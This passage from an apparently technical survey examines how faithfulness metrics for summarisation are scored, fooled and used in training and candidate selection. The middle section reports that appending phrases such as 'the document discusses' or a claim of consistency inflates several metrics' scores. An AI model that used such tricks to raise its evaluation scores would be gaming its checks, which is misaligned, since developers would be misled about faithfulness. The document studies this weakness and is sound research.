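|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Character F1 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Character IoU | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Using the broader reference lowers three of the scores and nearly doubles the fourth, although the scored annotations are the same. Changing the unit as well can have an even larger effect. In Belikova and Rykov's example, the score for one prediction ranges from 0.27 to 1.00.

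In the left-hand column, a person's character F1 against the majority is 0.65, close to GPT-5-mini's span F1 of 0.64 on Mu-SHROOM in SHAM-Bench. The two figures may not use exactly the same units or answers, but they suggest that a better detector would have little room to score higher on this dataset.

Span Coverage F1 handles disagreements in which one person's spans lie inside the other's, but these made up less than a quarter of the differing pairs. When two annotations partly overlapped, the metric averaged 0.35, compared with 0.66 for character F1.

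Another option is to stop treating one boundary as correct. In Mu-SHROOM's official scoring, a character belongs to the reference if more than half the annotators marked it, as *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) explains. But *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) also describes a second score, the correlation between the detector's probability for each character and the share of annotators who marked it. If half the annotators included "will cost", a detector does well on this score by giving those words a middling probability.

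### Scores that follow surface features

Even with perfect labels, a good score wouldn't show how a metric produces its ratings. A metric could score well by measuring how much text was copied from the source, as CTC's embedding matching may have done. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) investigated how much metrics rely on such shortcuts.

A small neural network was trained on six simple features of a summary: the word pairs it shares with the source, the share of its names that appear in the source, the similarity of its sentences to source sentences, the proportion of new words, the proportion of new sentences, and how much shorter it is than the source. The network was not given the text itself, and its training labels came from different datasets than the test data.

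The baseline performed about as well as SummaC-Conv, QuestEval and UniEval, which asks a language model yes-or-no questions about the summary. On summaries of dialogue, it did better than all three. AlignScore, MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4 beat it. Counting words was a similarly strong baseline for chat replies.

This doesn't prove that the weaker metrics rely on shortcuts, because a metric could reach the same accuracy without them. Ramprasad and Wallace therefore compared the scores of summaries before and after edits. In some unfaithful summaries, people had corrected the error. GPT-4 made other changes that shouldn't affect faithfulness, such as paraphrasing the summary or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source.

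| Metric | Effect of correcting the error | Effect of adding an irrelevant source sentence |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | No change | Large rise |
| SummaC-Conv | Small rise | Large rise |
| UniEval | Small rise | About the same rise |
| AlignScore | Large rise | About the same rise |
| MiniCheck | Large rise | Smaller rise |
| GPT-4, prompted | Large rise | Smaller rise |

For a metric that averages sentence scores, the values in the right-hand column result partly from the averaging itself. If a summary has one supported and one unsupported sentence, scoring 1 and 0, the average is 0.50. Adding a sentence copied from the source raises the average to 0.67, even though the summary still contains the unsupported sentence.

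Rewording a summary to include more negatives lowered its score on every metric, even when the meaning stayed the same. GPT-4 wrote the reworded summaries, and Ramprasad and Wallace checked only some of them, so a few may have introduced real errors.

They then tried to raise scores on purpose by adding text to the end of summaries. One addition was "the document discusses", chosen because it was common in high-scoring summaries. The other was a sentence claiming that the summary was consistent with the document. Either one raised the scores of SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting an error. On a set of 115 summaries, such tricks could raise scores three to eight times as much as switching from an older or smaller summariser to a larger one.

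Averaging seems to explain part of this too. In one example, MiniCheck gave 0.005 to the claim that water has "structural memory" and 0.98 to the bare phrase "The document discusses". Together they scored 0.49, the mean of the two. A UniEval example fits the same pattern. Using the lowest sentence score instead would have kept the combined score at 0.005, but it wouldn't help if a system replaced the whole summary with that phrase.

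Some added sentences raised scores, but a generic remark about complex topics needing "a multifaceted approach" lowered them on all the metrics. The misleading phrases had little effect on QuestEval's scores and lowered GPT-4's, sometimes with an explanation in its output that the phrase was misleading. However, GPT-4's score rose when a disclaimer that interpretations may differ replaced the entire summary.

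### Choosing and training summaries with a metric

A weakness like this does more harm when a developer uses the metric to train a summariser, because training rewards whatever raises the score. Ye and colleagues train with both SummaC-Conv, which is vulnerable to the added phrases, and SBERTScore, which compares the summary's sentences with those of the source. To guard against the weakness, they train only on pairs of summaries that both metrics rank the same way, which excludes 27% to 37% of pairs. The summaries in each pair are worded very similarly so that the summariser learns about errors rather than style.

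Ye and colleagues evaluated the results with AlignScore and FactCC, which they hadn't used in training. The table shows the scores for XSum articles. The last column shows ChatGPT's comparison of the overall quality of summaries from before and after training.

| Summariser | AlignScore | FactCC | ChatGPT preferred the trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 → 86.6 | 65.7 → 83.3 | 51.4% |
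| GPT-J | 59.7 → 75.8 | 62.4 → 80.6 | 44.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 86.1 → 88.7 | 75.1 → 77.4 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 82.5 → 83.2 | 75.9 → 80.5 | 39.0% |

The gains on AlignScore and FactCC show that the summarisers didn't just learn quirks of the two training metrics. For BART, the agreement filter raised AlignScore from 78.5 to 86.6.

But the four metrics may share weaknesses. A summariser that learned to stay closer to the article's wording could score higher on all four without making fewer mistakes. The newer models also gained much less than BART and GPT-J.

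Training may also make summaries less detailed. ChatGPT often preferred the untrained summariser because its summaries gave more detail, and Ye and colleagues say that their trained models leave out details that might be wrong. This reduces errors, and ChatGPT did find fewer factual errors after training, but a faithfulness metric doesn't measure the information readers lose. No people rated the summaries, so it is unclear how much of BART's 25-point gain a reader would notice.

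*Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization* (Liu, Brahma and Henao, 2026) also uses metrics as a target, but does so by training a lightweight model to predict other metrics' scores. That model will tend to reproduce their mistakes.

A metric can also choose among finished summaries, which requires no training. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, use minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate that agrees best with other samples from the same model. The idea is that an invented detail is unlikely to appear in many samples. Their system writes 16 candidates and 64 comparison summaries. An entailment metric called MENLI measures how well each candidate agrees with the comparison summaries, and either FENICE or FIZZ checks it against the source. Both of these split a summary into facts.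 After putting the two scores on the same scale, the system combines them as

$$\text{score} = 0.75 \times \text{consensus} + 0.25 \times \text{consistency}$$

On metrics that the system hadn't optimised, results depended on how the model generated its candidate summaries. With random sampling on CNN/DailyMail, choosing by consensus and FENICE raised the FIZZ score from 39.4 to 52.4. FENICE alone raised it further, to 55.8, so consensus didn't help on this measure. With diverse beam search, a more systematic way of generating candidates, the same combination lowered the FIZZ score from 68.4 to 65.9.

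Soetedjo and colleagues then had people rate candidate summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles on a scale from 1 to 5. BART generated the candidates with diverse beam search.

| Summary | Factuality | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| BART's usual output | 4.79 | 4.19 |
| Chosen by consensus alone | 4.74 | 4.31 |
| Chosen by consensus and FENICE | 4.87 | 4.30 |
| Chosen by consensus and FIZZ | 4.77 | 3.99 |
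| Human reference | 4.57 | 3.32 |

They conclude that the ratings support their method, and the FENICE version has the best overall average. But on factuality, one version gained 0.08 points and the other two lost slightly. BART's usual output was already rated close to the maximum, so the ratings had little room to rise. Raters would also hide an improvement if they forgave or overlooked a single false sentence.

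Soetedjo and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.70 between raters, but this overstates the agreement because, for each article, they used only the two raters out of three who agreed best. If all three ranked five summaries at random, the best-matching pair would still have an average correlation of roughly 0.35.

Human judgements have confirmed clearer gains when the detector was trained on errors marked by people, as in RAGTruth's selection experiment and the training that used RAG-HAT's detector.
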